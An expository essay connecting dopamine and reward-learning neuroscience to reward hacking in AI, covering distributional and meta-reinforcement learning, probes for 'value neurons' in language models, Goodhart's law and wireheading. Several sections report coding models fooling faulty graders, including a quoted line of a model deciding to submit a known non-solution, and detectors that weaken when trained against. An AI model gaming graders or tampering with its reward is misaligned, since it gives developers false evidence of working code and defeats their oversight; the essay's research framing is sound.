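Neuroscientists adopted the prediction error from machine learning in the 1990s, and the two fields have exchanged ideas since. The theory that a learner makes many predictions at once was first used in game-playing programs and then applied to mouse brains. A theory of how the prefrontal cortex learns also came from machine learning. In 2026 a team took an idea from neuroscience and searched language models for counterparts of the brain's reward cells. Each of these theories has consequences for reward hacking, although none was designed to stop it.

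### Many predictions at once

Ordinary temporal-difference learning gives each state one value, the average reward to expect. A cue that always brings 5 drops of juice therefore gets the same value as a cue that brings 0 or 10 at even odds. Distributional reinforcement learning, which Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos developed for video-game agents in 2017, distinguishes the two cues. In the version applied to the brain, the learner has many predictors of the same reward, and each predictor gives a different relative weight to rewards that are better or worse than it predicted.

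Suppose a predictor learns at rate α⁺ from positive errors and at rate α⁻ from negative ones. With rewards of 0 or 10 at even odds, it stops drifting when the two pulls cancel:

α⁺ × (10 − V) = α⁻ × V

A balanced predictor, with equal rates for positive and negative errors, settles at 5. If positive errors count three times as much, the equation becomes 3 × (10 − V) = V, which gives 7.5. At that level, a reward of 10 is 2.5 better than predicted, and three times 2.5 offsets the shortfall of 7.5 when no reward comes. The table gives the results for four cues and three predictors.

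| Reward after the cue | Bad surprises count triple | Balanced | Good surprises count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 or 6, even odds | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 0 or 10, even odds | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20 one time in four, otherwise 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

All four cues have the same average, but each produces a different row. With enough predictors, the row determines the whole distribution. Learning distributions can at least double the performance of game-playing agents, partly because it improves the network's internal representation of the game.

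In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested whether dopamine neurons represent a distribution of possible rewards rather than only the average. They measured each neuron's reversal point, the amount of water at which its response changes from a decrease in firing to an increase. The standard theory predicts that all neurons share one reversal point, at the average reward, while the distributional theory predicts that it varies between neurons, so the same amount of water should raise firing in some and lower it in others.

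A reanalysis of recordings from mice that had received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, found that neurons differed in the amount at which they switched from firing more slowly than usual to firing faster. Some switched between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. When 5 microlitres came, 13 of 40 neurons fired faster than usual and 10 fired more slowly. Switching points from one half of the trials predicted those from the other half, so the differences were not noise. In a second experiment, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Ten of 31 neurons responded to the 50% odour in a significantly optimistic way and nine in a significantly pessimistic way, compared with about three in all expected by chance.

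The theory also predicts that neurons with high reversal points respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones, like the predictor that settles at 7.5, and they did. Dabney and colleagues reconstructed a rough version of the true distribution of water amounts from the neurons' firing, including several of its peaks.

The recordings came from only eleven mice, and most of the neurons were recorded in separate sessions, so a neuron might have looked optimistic because the mouse expected more reward that day. The mice's licking, a sign of what they expected, did not vary with the neurons' optimism, which counts against this explanation.

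Other laboratories have since found similar patterns elsewhere in the brain. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates that differ in optimism and in how fast they learn from good and bad surprises. Adam Lowet and colleagues, in the *Nature* paper *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (2025), found that activity in the mouse striatum distinguishes odours that predict rewards with the same average but a different spread. D1 cells mainly encoded the upper end of the distribution and D2 cells the lower end. When the researchers destroyed the dopamine fibres to the striatum, the code for spread became disorganised while the code for the average survived. This study is better evidence than the 2020 correlations because the experimenters intervened.

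Researchers do not yet know how each error signal reaches the right predictor. The simplest form of the theory requires separate channels, but *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* includes a model in which D1 and D2 cells learn at different rates from one shared error.

Distributional learning offers only limited help against reward hacking. Suppose a coding agent can attempt an honest repair, which has a 60% chance of earning a reward of 1 and otherwise earns 0, or write special cases for half of the tests and get 0.5 every time. A learner that maximises average reward prefers the honest repair. A cautious learner might instead use a predictor that gives negative prediction errors three times the weight of positive ones. Its predicted value for the honest repair, V, settles where 0.6 × (1 − V) = 3 × 0.4 × V, at about 0.33. This is below 0.5,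 so the cautious learner writes the special cases. Caution about reward can favour an exploit because honest work on hard problems is risky, while a good exploit is reliable.

Caution could help when the uncertainty is about the grader, for instance when several reward models disagree about an answer. But if all the predictors learn from the same faulty grader, they will all learn its errors.

### Many time horizons

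Neurons may also differ in their discount factor, γ. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, another 2025 *Nature* paper, Paul Masset and colleagues found that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount future reward at different rates. Neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in another. Margarida Sousa and colleagues combined the two ideas in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, published in *Nature* the same year. They could estimate how much reward was coming, and when, from 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to a cue. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, the horizons are long in the lower part of the striatum and become shorter towards its upper outer part.

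A learner that mixes horizons can reverse its preference between two rewards as they get closer. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) modelled this effect in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, long before these recordings. For example, a learner might average two predictors, with γ of 0.5 and 0.9 per day. Offered 6 today or 10 in two days, it values the later reward at 10 × (0.25 + 0.81) / 2 = 5.3 and takes the 6. Six days earlier, it would have valued the same rewards at 1.6 and 2.2 and preferred to wait. A learner with a single γ never reverses its preference like this.

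People often act against their own considered aims, as when someone decides on Monday to skip Saturday's drink and then has it. A mixture of time horizons can produce this even if the reward function has no fault. For machines, a longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. The cleaning robot would keep pouring fluid down the drain at any value of the discount factor γ, because no later reward depends on the kitchen being clean.

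### A learner inside a learner

Monkeys and people can change their behaviour after one surprise, which is hard to explain if dopamine changes connections slowly, over many trials, as the usual account holds. Jane Wang and colleagues offered an explanation in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018). They modelled the prefrontal cortex as a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next and can hold a memory of recent events. At each step the network received its latest observation, last action and last reward. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, standing in for dopamine, adjusted the network's weights over a long series of related tasks.

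Wang's team then froze the weights and gave the network new tasks. It still learned, through changes in its activity alone, because the slow learning algorithm had produced a second, faster one inside the network.

The model reproduced several known results. One came from an experiment in the 1940s, in which the psychologist Harry Harlow had monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, and replaced the pair every few trials. After hundreds of pairs, the monkeys needed only one trial with each new pair to know which object to pick, and the model learned to do the same.

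The network also reproduced behaviour in the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one of two places but occasionally to the other, and each place may give a reward. When a choice leads to the less likely place and a reward follows, a learner that simply repeats rewarded actions makes the same first choice again, whereas a planner switches because the other choice usually leads there. The network switched, although the algorithm that trained it does no planning.

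These comparisons used existing data, so they were a fairly weak test. Ryoma Hattori and colleagues ran a stronger one in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). Their mice chose between two options whose odds of reward kept switching, and over many sessions they became better at adjusting. When the experimenters blocked the chemistry that changes connections between neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, the mice stopped improving. Mice that were already experts could still adjust from trial to trial despite the block, but they adjusted less well when the experimenters silenced the region's activity. This fits the theory that slow learning changes the connections while fast learning happens in the activity.

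Language models also learn from the prompt, without any change to their weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a simplified two-step game in text. It improved over 30 rounds, while the 8-billion-weight version stayed at chance. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activity into simpler features, to look for a feature that behaved like a prediction error. Although Llama was trained only to predict text, the best match had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of a standard algorithm. Switching off this feature made Llama play worse.

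The practical lesson for reward hacking is that freezing a model's weights does not stop it from learning. An agent may discover halfway through a task that it can read the tests, and exploit this even if training never rewarded that trick. An audit that looks only for exploits learned in training would miss this one. Wang's theory doesn't include a remedy. Its fast learner receives reward as one more observation, so anyone who can falsify that observation can mislead it.

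### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons" in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked in language models for counterparts of dopamine neurons and of the prefrontal neurons that represent how valuable an option is. The "neurons" they describe in the models are single positions in the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, so "units" is a more neutral word.

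To find "value neurons", researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the units of one layer and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested it after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. When they removed the units that the probe relied on least, it did about as well with less than 1% of the layer's units.

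Many of the same units turned up on different tests, and also in a model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of units in that model with those in two versions trained by reinforcement learning, and found an overlap of about 0.28, against 0.005 by chance. Reinforcement learning therefore can't have created these units from nothing.

The predictions are only modestly accurate. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the "value neurons" averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it scored higher than the "value neurons" on both sets. The probe may partly measure how hard a question looks. The score rises above 0.8 at the end of an answer, when the model's full reasoning is available.

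A 7-billion-weight model solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems. Setting the top 1% of "value neurons" in one layer to zero reduced this to 20.3% on average over four layers, and to 1.2% in the worst layer. Setting a random 1% of units to zero left it at 74.6%.

This shows that the units matter, but not that the model was using an expectation of reward. Some units in language models carry unusually large numbers, and setting those to zero may garble everything that follows, whatever the units represent. Xu and colleagues checked this in one layer by silencing units that earlier research had identified as unusually large or influential. Silencing the most damaging of these sets reduced accuracy to 65.8%, while silencing the "value neurons" reduced it to 37.0%, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A better test would be to raise or lower the units slightly and see whether the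 model becomes more or less ready to give up or check its work.

To find "dopamine neurons", they trained another probe to predict jumps in the chance of success from one paragraph of an answer to the next. The activity of one unit in the fifth layer rises when a model that began with low confidence finds the key step, and falls when a confident model makes a mistake. The overall match is looser than these examples suggest. Averaged over all layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and estimated errors was at most 0.28.

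The signal still improved accuracy on the maths problems. Xu and colleagues had models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a version at random and 67.3% for the best alternative method.

They call the intervention results preliminary, and list the size of the units' activity and the stability of the probes as possible confounds. They have not studied models with more than 32 billion weights, or tasks where reward is hard to define, such as open-ended writing. They credit Nell Watson's independent, pre-registered replication with improving their understanding of the results, but don't say in that passage what it found. They describe the names as an analogy of role, which does not establish any biological correspondence.

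### Predicting an error without teaching anything

The analogy is weakest for learning, where dopamine matters most. In the loop that Campbell and colleagues traced in mice, the error signal drives learning. Nobody has shown that a language model's "dopamine neurons" do the same. The model's weights don't change while it is in use, and during training the engineers' program calculates the error from the grader's scores without reading these units. The units may only detect that the prospects of success have changed, without driving any learning.

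The feature that Demircan's team found fits the name better, because switching it off impaired learning within the prompt. But it might have supported the choices in some other way, such as by keeping track of which rewards were good.

Campbell's experiment, in which bursts of dopamine stood in for water, suggests a way to test whether a language model's "dopamine neurons" drive learning within the prompt. A researcher could give the model two equally good options in a text game, activate these units each time it picks the first, and see whether it comes to prefer that option.

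### Could such units reveal reward hacking?

Xu's probes were trained on maths problems with reliable answers, where an answer is marked correct only if it is correct. In a reward hack, the model can score well without being correct. The activity of "value neurons" should therefore stay high during a hack if they track the expected score, and fall if they track correctness. One could train two probes on a model with a faulty grader, one to predict the grader's verdict and the other the true result, and raise an alarm when they disagree. No published study seems to have done this with Xu's units, and Xu et al. describe a link between the units and reward-seeking as an untested hypothesis. "Dopamine neurons" look less promising as an alarm, because a hack that has become routine no longer produces a prediction error.

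Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, came closest. They trained an open coding model with a faulty grader that it could fool in three ways, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer. They used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to check whether its programs worked. By the end of training, the pass rate was 0.86 on the faulty grader and 0.12 on the complete tests.

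At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and what weakness in the grader could explain that. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting the grader, and then at describing exploits. All three abilities improved before hacking became common, and among models that still rarely hacked, high scores predicted later hacking. In an illustrative series, the model at step 40 used the trick object and judged it a proper solution. At step 140, its reasoning stated that this did not solve the problem and continued, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit."

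Beigi and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity for each of the three abilities. Removing all three patterns reduced hacking and left most of the model's coding skill intact, which makes the intervention more informative than silencing "value neurons", which ruined the model's maths. When they switched to an accurate reward, hacking declined, but the model could still predict the faulty grader. Hacking returned quickly when they brought that grader back, just as mice quickly relearn an extinguished response to a tone.

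So a model can represent the grader's verdict separately from the truth, and that knowledge gives early warning. One weakness of the study is that its questions mention the grader, so they may bring out knowledge that the model wasn't using when it wrote its programs.

Another experiment suggests that reward acts on something more general. *How's it going reinforcement learning in language models*, a summary of work at New York University with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, describes training models in mazes where one neutral emoji brought reward and another brought punishment. The activity patterns for the two outcomes pointed in opposite directions. Pushing activity along this line changed models' confidence, their tendency to backtrack and the sentiment of their answers, even in models that had never seen the maze. Position on the line also tracked whether answers to maths questions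 were correct. A successful hack combines a high reward with a wrong answer, and nobody has reported where it falls on this line.

Detectors that learn to recognize hacking from a model's internal activity, without using reward, already work well. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) detected hacking while a model was still writing, although the signal came early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined internal activity with features of the finished code. Given an honest and a cheating attempt at the same problem, their detector ranked the cheating one as more suspicious 99.7% of the time. When they used its output as a penalty in training, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. Their prompts invited the shortcuts, though, and a model that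 hides its cheating may be harder to catch.

Training against such a detector turns it into another proxy. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tested this with a number puzzle that models could solve by peeking, which was forbidden. Penalising the internal pattern for peeking reduced peeking to at most 0.4% of attempts, whereas discarding attempts that involved peeking did not reliably work. The original detector became less reliable as training went on, but a newly fitted one still scored 0.97 to 0.98 out of 1 when the trained models reread attempts by the original model. This shows that the trained models still represented peeking, but not that the detector would catch a new trick they developed themselves.

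## Why reward signals come apart from the goals they stand for

When engineers train a model against a detector, the detector becomes another proxy, even if it worked well before training. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 in a paper on monetary policy. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that Goodhart's law, reward hacking in machines and addiction come from one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. If they are right, a remedy that works in one field has a fair chance of working in the others.

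### The argument for a single mechanism

In this argument, a regulator is anything that pursues a goal by giving feedback, and an agent is anything the feedback acts on. In 1902, the French officials who governed Hanoi wanted fewer rats, so they paid a bounty for each rat's tail. The officials were the regulator, the residents were the agents, and tails were the proxy. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails were soon running through the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty.

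The first premise is that a regulator with a goal usually has to use a proxy for it. The regulator often can't observe the goal directly, just as nobody could count the rats in Hanoi's sewers. It also can't foresee all the consequences of an action, and it has to put its options on a single scale to rank them consistently.

The next premise is that rewarding a proxy makes it a worse measure of the goal. Killing a wild rat served the goal and also produced a tail. Blocking a sewer would have served the goal without producing any tails, and breeding rats produced tails while making the problem worse. The number of dead rats was a reasonable measure of pest control until the bounty gave people a reason to breed them. Actions that raise only the proxy often take less effort than actions that also serve the goal, so agents who look for the easiest way to earn the reward tend to find them.

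Finally, the proxy drifts away from the goal unless something counteracts the drift. Managers have a reason to fix sales targets that no longer have much to do with profit, because the company may otherwise go bankrupt. The failure is often only partial. School grades, for example, have inflated but still carry some information.

A proxy can diverge from its goal without anyone cheating on purpose. Opossum mothers sometimes bear more young than they have teats, and in 1920 a biologist watched 18 newborns race for 13 teats. Speed in this race is a proxy for health, and newborns have evolved unusually strong forearms. A newborn that puts its growth into its arms can therefore beat a healthier one that grew evenly.

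The argument's least well-supported claim is that proxies diverge more from their goals in more complex systems, because these systems offer more ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. John and colleagues admit that this still needs rigorous testing.

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified the ways a proxy can diverge from its goal. A high score may partly reflect luck. If an answer's score is its quality plus an equally variable random error, an answer that scores 10 points above average is only about 5 points better than average. A proxy can also fail at extremes. Fluid use stopped tracking cleanliness when the cleaning robot used far more fluid than a floor needs. Or a learner can interfere with the measurement, as when the robot spins its meter, and agents with aims of their own may do this deliberately. These problems need different remedies. Averaging several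 independent scores reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the robot can spin every meter.

### Regulator and agent inside one brain

John and colleagues take the brain's goal to be the organism's fitness or wellbeing. The regulator is a circuit that links the prefrontal cortex, the thalamus and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, and determines which behaviour gets priority. The agents are neural representations, such as the pattern of activity that stands for eating a biscuit. They compete for attention, time and stronger connections. Dopamine signals, and the connection strengths that result from them, are the proxy for value.

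An action that releases dopamine strengthens its representation in the brain, whether or not the action benefits the person. A drug that raises dopamine directly therefore strengthens the representation of taking it. Training a language model works much the same way. The training algorithm is the regulator and the model's possible behaviours are the agents. Training strengthens a trick that fools the grader because a high score followed it.

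John and colleagues do not clearly identify the regulator in the brain. In their overview of examples, they list it as "Organism, meta-cognition", which suggests the whole person, but in their detailed account they give the role to the circuit. If the regulator is the person, self-control is part of the regulation that fails in addiction, whereas if it is the circuit, self-control is an outside constraint on it. The theory is hard to test because it allows both readings. It also assumes that dopamine stands for value, which Namboodiri's group disputes.

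The psychiatrist George Ainslie raises a more basic problem in a commentary published with the article. Addictive and ordinary choices use the same reward process, so nothing in that process marks an addiction as a failure. Some economists have even argued that people who take drugs simply prefer to. Ainslie proposes that we look at how preferences change over time. A reward has hijacked someone if it produces only a temporary preference, whereas a real goal survives such episodes. A smoker who decides every morning to quit and smokes every evening has only a temporary preference for smoking.

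This test doesn't rely on attributing purposes to evolution, and a clinician could apply it by asking the patient on different days. It doesn't carry over to machines, though. A coding model that cheats on every task has a stable preference, but its behaviour is still reward hacking because the engineers wanted working code.

### Proxies that do not get worse

Bruce Burns, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, points out in another commentary that people constantly use proxies without setting off this process. One example is a heuristic, which replaces a hard question with an easier one. People judging how common plane crashes are may go by how easily they can remember one. Ease of recall is a poor proxy for frequency when newspapers cover every crash, but it doesn't get worse with use. Burns suggests this is because memory has no goals that conflict with the person's own. He concludes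 that the remedy for proxy failure may be agents who share the regulator's goal rather than a better proxy.

The example is good, but conflicting goals can't be the whole explanation, because the representations in an addict's brain have no goals of their own, and neither do an AI's possible strategies. Burns also mentions a simpler explanation, which is that heuristics lack the feedback, since nothing rewards memory for making crashes easy to recall. This fits the theory of proxy failure and shows where it stops applying. It also suggests that a measure of cheating will stay accurate longer if engineers only watch it than if they train on it. Even watching is not completely safe, because engineers who discard every model that scores badly are selecting for models that score well.

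Jakob Kapeller and colleagues, who study the sociology of science, object that many proxies are bad from the start. Scientific publishers make profits of 20% to 40%, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without pay. Profit is therefore a poor measure of how well these firms perform, even without a feedback loop to distort it.

In AI, the two problems need different remedies. Engineers can tell them apart by checking how well the proxy tracks the goal before and after training. If it tracked the goal poorly from the start, they need a better proxy. If it tracked the goal well at first and then stopped, a better proxy may fail in the same way, so they should also consider training less hard on the proxy. The reward model that gave higher scores to answers about goblins was flawed before training began, and training then spread the effect through the language model's answers.

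### When a proxy is safe: the formal definition

Joar Skalse, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues defined reward hacking mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare a proxy reward with the true reward, which captures exactly what the designers want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward.

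Suppose the cleaning robot makes one choice per shift. It can stay idle, mop, or pour its fluid down the drain. If it pours the fluid, a few splashes clean a little of the floor.

| Policy | True reward | Points for fluid | Points with a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mop | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Pour | 1 | 200 | 20 |

The original rule is hackable because switching from mopping to pouring raises the points from 20 to 200 but lowers the true reward from 10 to 1. If the engineers cap the points at 20 per shift, the rule becomes unhackable for these three policies. Switching from mopping to pouring no longer raises the points, and switching from idleness to mopping or pouring raises both the points and the true reward.

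The cap is no longer safe if the robot can also choose at random. If it tosses a coin each shift to decide whether to mop or stay idle, it averages 10 points and a true reward of 5. If it then switches to pouring every shift, its average rises to 20 points but its true reward falls to 1.

The general result follows from a geometrical argument. Each random mixture of the three policies is a point in a triangle with the pure policies at its corners. Mixtures with the same true reward lie on a straight line across the triangle, and so do mixtures with the same proxy reward. If these two sets of lines run in different directions, moving in some direction from any point inside the triangle raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The proxy is safe only if the lines are parallel and both rewards rise in the same direction, or if the proxy reward is the same everywhere.

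Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds for far more than three policies. When a learner can use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, and the designers care at all which one it uses, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give all of them the same score. A proxy that matches the true ranking is as hard to write down as the goal itself, and one that scores every policy the same is useless. If the learner can choose only from a finite list of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without doing either, as the capped rule shows.

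The theorem shows that the danger doesn't depend on complexity, since it arises even when an agent has only three options and can choose randomly among them. But the theorem proves only that a harmful change exists. It doesn't establish whether training will find that change, and it doesn't distinguish a tiny loss of true reward from a disaster. Complexity probably matters more for how many exploits there are and how easy they are to find.

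The theorem also limits a remedy that Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose in their commentary. They argue that having diverse goals protects the brain, because separate circuits in the hypothalamus serve feeding, drinking and mating, and no single goal normally dominates for long. In their view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on one goal. Engineers could imitate this diversity by adding up several reward functions, but a sum with fixed weights is itself a reward function, so the theorem still applies. The brain's weights change, since a large meal makes more food less rewarding.

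### Sweetness without sugar

Sweet taste is a proxy for energy. Sugar binds to receptors on the tongue, which signal the brain long before the body digests it. The sweetener aspartame binds to the same receptors and is about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so a drink needs very little of it and contains almost no energy.

Diet drinks defeat the evolutionary purpose of the sweetness receptor, but people usually buy them because they want sweetness without the energy. John and colleagues call it proxy appropriation when someone uses the failure of a lower-level proxy to serve a higher-level aim.

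Taste alone may give the brain more information than this suggests. *Nutritional regulation of metabolism-dependent and-independent glucosensing in the mammalian taste system* (2026) reports that glucose and fructose with the same number of calories produce different patterns of activity in the brain's taste system.

The brain also receives slower information from the gut. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2022) showed that fat attracts animals even if they have no working sense of taste. Fat in the intestine activates neurons in the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain, and this signal drives the preference.

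In November 2026 *Nature* published a study of how the brain links such signals to flavours. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) describes the discovery as a specialised dopamine pathway. In the preprint, *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, Grove, Hakimi and colleagues gave mice two flavoured drinks. Licking one triggered an infusion of glucose straight into the stomach, and licking the other an infusion of water. Over six days, the mice's preference for the flavour that came with glucose rose from 35% to 81%. It hardly changed (48% to 53%) in mice whose midbrain dopamine neurons the experimenters silenced during training. These mice still ate familiar foods normally and learned to avoid a flavour that came before nausea.

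Nutrients infused into the stomachs of mice raised dopamine in the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps animals learn what things are worth. The rise began about 48 seconds after the nutrients arrived and lasted until about nine minutes after the infusion ended. It was strongest at the front of the region and on the left side of the brain. But in the nucleus accumbens, dopamine peaked almost as soon as a mouse began to drink and did not respond to nutrients in the stomach.

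The experimenters then gave mice flavoured drinks without calories and, 20 seconds later, stimulated the dopamine fibres at the front of the amygdala. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with stimulation. Stimulating dopamine fibres in four other places, including the nucleus accumbens, did not produce a preference. The late signal in the amygdala is therefore enough to teach a mouse to prefer a drink with no nutritional value.

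The late signal may also correct the early one. Many cells at the front of the amygdala respond to sweet tastes, and at first they respond to sucralose, a sweetener without calories, much as they do to sucrose. Over a single session, their response to sucralose shrank while their response to sucrose held steady. We would expect this if the gut's signal maintains the response to tastes that bring calories. But the result comes from only one session, and it doesn't show that mice stop wanting sucralose.

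There is less evidence in people. In one scanning study, dopamine release after a milkshake was concentrated in the same part of the left amygdala, and in another this area was more active after a glucose drink than after water. Neither study shows that the signal changes what people like. In idw's press release about the study, *Wie das Gehirn lernt, Kaffee, Schokolade und Milchshakes zu mögen* (2026), Zachary Knight, who led the work in San Francisco, gives the example of coffee, which he says tastes better once the brain has linked it to the effect of caffeine. That is plausible, but the experiments he describes used nutrients, not caffeine.

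### The gut's check is also a proxy

For sugar, the late dopamine signal depends on SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose through the wall of the intestine. Fructose contains as much energy as glucose but does not use this protein, and Grove and colleagues found that it triggered no dopamine release at the front of the amygdala. MDG, a relative of glucose that the body can't burn for energy, did trigger it. So the signal does not reliably track whether a substance provides energy. Ordinary sweeteners still don't trigger it, because a molecule can taste sweet without using SGLT1.

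The check also works only for some kinds of learning. Mice can learn to lick a flavoured drink for an infusion of nutrients, but they don't learn to press a lever for one. Animals seem to link the gut's signal to flavours and not to whatever else they were doing. In pilot tests, the mice learned only when the nutrients overlapped in time with the flavour. Animals can learn about poisons across much longer delays, though. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* (2025) offers the explanation that the brain reactivates its representation of the flavour when the feedback from the gut arrives, so that the two are active together.

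### Delayed checks on AI outputs

AI developers could use a similar arrangement. Automatic tests score a program within minutes, much as taste provides a quick signal about a drink. A slower check might be an expert's review or a record of whether the program still works after a month of use. Engineers have a big advantage over the brain because they can store every attempt and match a result to the right one weeks later. But the model may train on thousands of other attempts in the meantime, and a hack that passes the automatic tests may become routine before the slower check detects it.

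Slow checks are hard to run on every attempt, so engineers would probably apply them to a sample. Suppose cheating always passes the fast tests and earns a reward of 1, while honest work earns 0.6 on average. The engineers later check a share q of all attempts, never make a mistake, and subtract a penalty P for each cheat they find. Cheating then earns 1 − qP on average, so honest work earns more when qP is greater than 0.4. With a penalty of 4, checking slightly more than 10% of attempts is enough.

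This works only if the engineers attach the penalty to the original attempt. If the penalty reached the learner as an ordinary reward 20 moves later, with a discount factor of 0.9, it would count for only about 12% (0.9²⁰) of its size. The engineers would then have to check more than 82% of attempts.

They could also use the slow verdicts to retrain the fast grader so that it stops rewarding the exploit. The shrinking response to sucralose hints that the brain does something like this. A corrected grader would affect every later attempt, including the ones nobody checks, but it might generalize wrongly from a small sample.

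Researchers could test whether a delayed check limits hacking by building on the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, in which a coding model learned to fool a faulty grader. One group of models would train on that grader alone. A second would also receive results from a complete set of tests on 10% of its attempts, a fixed number of training steps later. A third would receive the same results immediately, to show how much the delay weakens the check. A fourth would receive delayed results shuffled between attempts, so that it got just as many penalties but couldn't learn from them which attempts were cheats. The researchers would then measure cheating in all four groups with tests not used in training.

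If the second group cheated much less than the fourth, the delayed information would have caused the difference. The experiment should also include an exploit that fools both the fast grader and the complete tests, just as MDG activates the gut's sensor. If the models switched to that exploit, the check would have changed how they cheated without reducing the cheating.

Researchers could run a similar experiment by giving mice equally sweet solutions of sucralose and sucrose for several weeks, and silencing the dopamine fibres that reach the front of the amygdala in half of the mice. If feedback from the gut limits the appeal of sweeteners, the untreated mice should gradually turn to sucrose, while the others should keep drinking both.

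## Taking control of the reward signal: brain stimulation, drugs and tampering by AI agents

A sweetener causes a false reading in a sensor on the tongue but leaves the rest of the reward system alone. An electrode in the brain, or a dose of cocaine, bypasses the senses and changes the reward signal directly. AI researchers call this wireheading, and use the same word for an AI agent that sets its own score. People often claim, by extension, that addiction is reward hacking by a brain. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) comes close to this claim when it describes substance addiction as a human form of wireheading. Whether the claim is right depends on how addictive drugs affect learning, and neuroscientists have had a precise theory of that to test since 2004.

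### Rats that worked for electric current

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of their own brains. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes the method and the results to date. Two thin silver wires ran from the rat's skull to a chosen spot in its brain, and stepping on a pedal closed the circuit. One press gave at most half a second of current, so the rat had to let go and press again to get more. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly because it was in the way, and five times an hour or less after that. If the current was rewarding, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. With the wires at the back of the hypothalamus, they often reached 5,000 presses an hour.

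To test whether the current merely set off a compulsive movement in a cramped box, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats took over 100 seconds to reach it on the first run of the first day. On the first runs of the next three days they took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds, although they had received no current since the day before. They must have remembered where the pedal was and headed for it. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats endured more pain for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

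Olds found that a rat's appetite for current was almost unlimited at some brain sites and ran out at others. One rat with wires in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate. Another rat, with wires further forward, pressed 1,000 times when it had the pedal for one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours. This variation is missing when people retell the experiments, as they often do, as the story of an animal that forgets to eat and sleep. Olds also found that hunger and other basic drives often changed how much a rat wanted the current, which suggests that the current was entering circuits that normally handle food and sex.

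### A patient with her hand on the dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known human case, a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She could adjust the current herself, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. According to the clinical description quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst stage she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to adjust the dial. She frequently tampered with the device to get a stronger current, and at times she begged to have her access to it limited but soon demanded it back.

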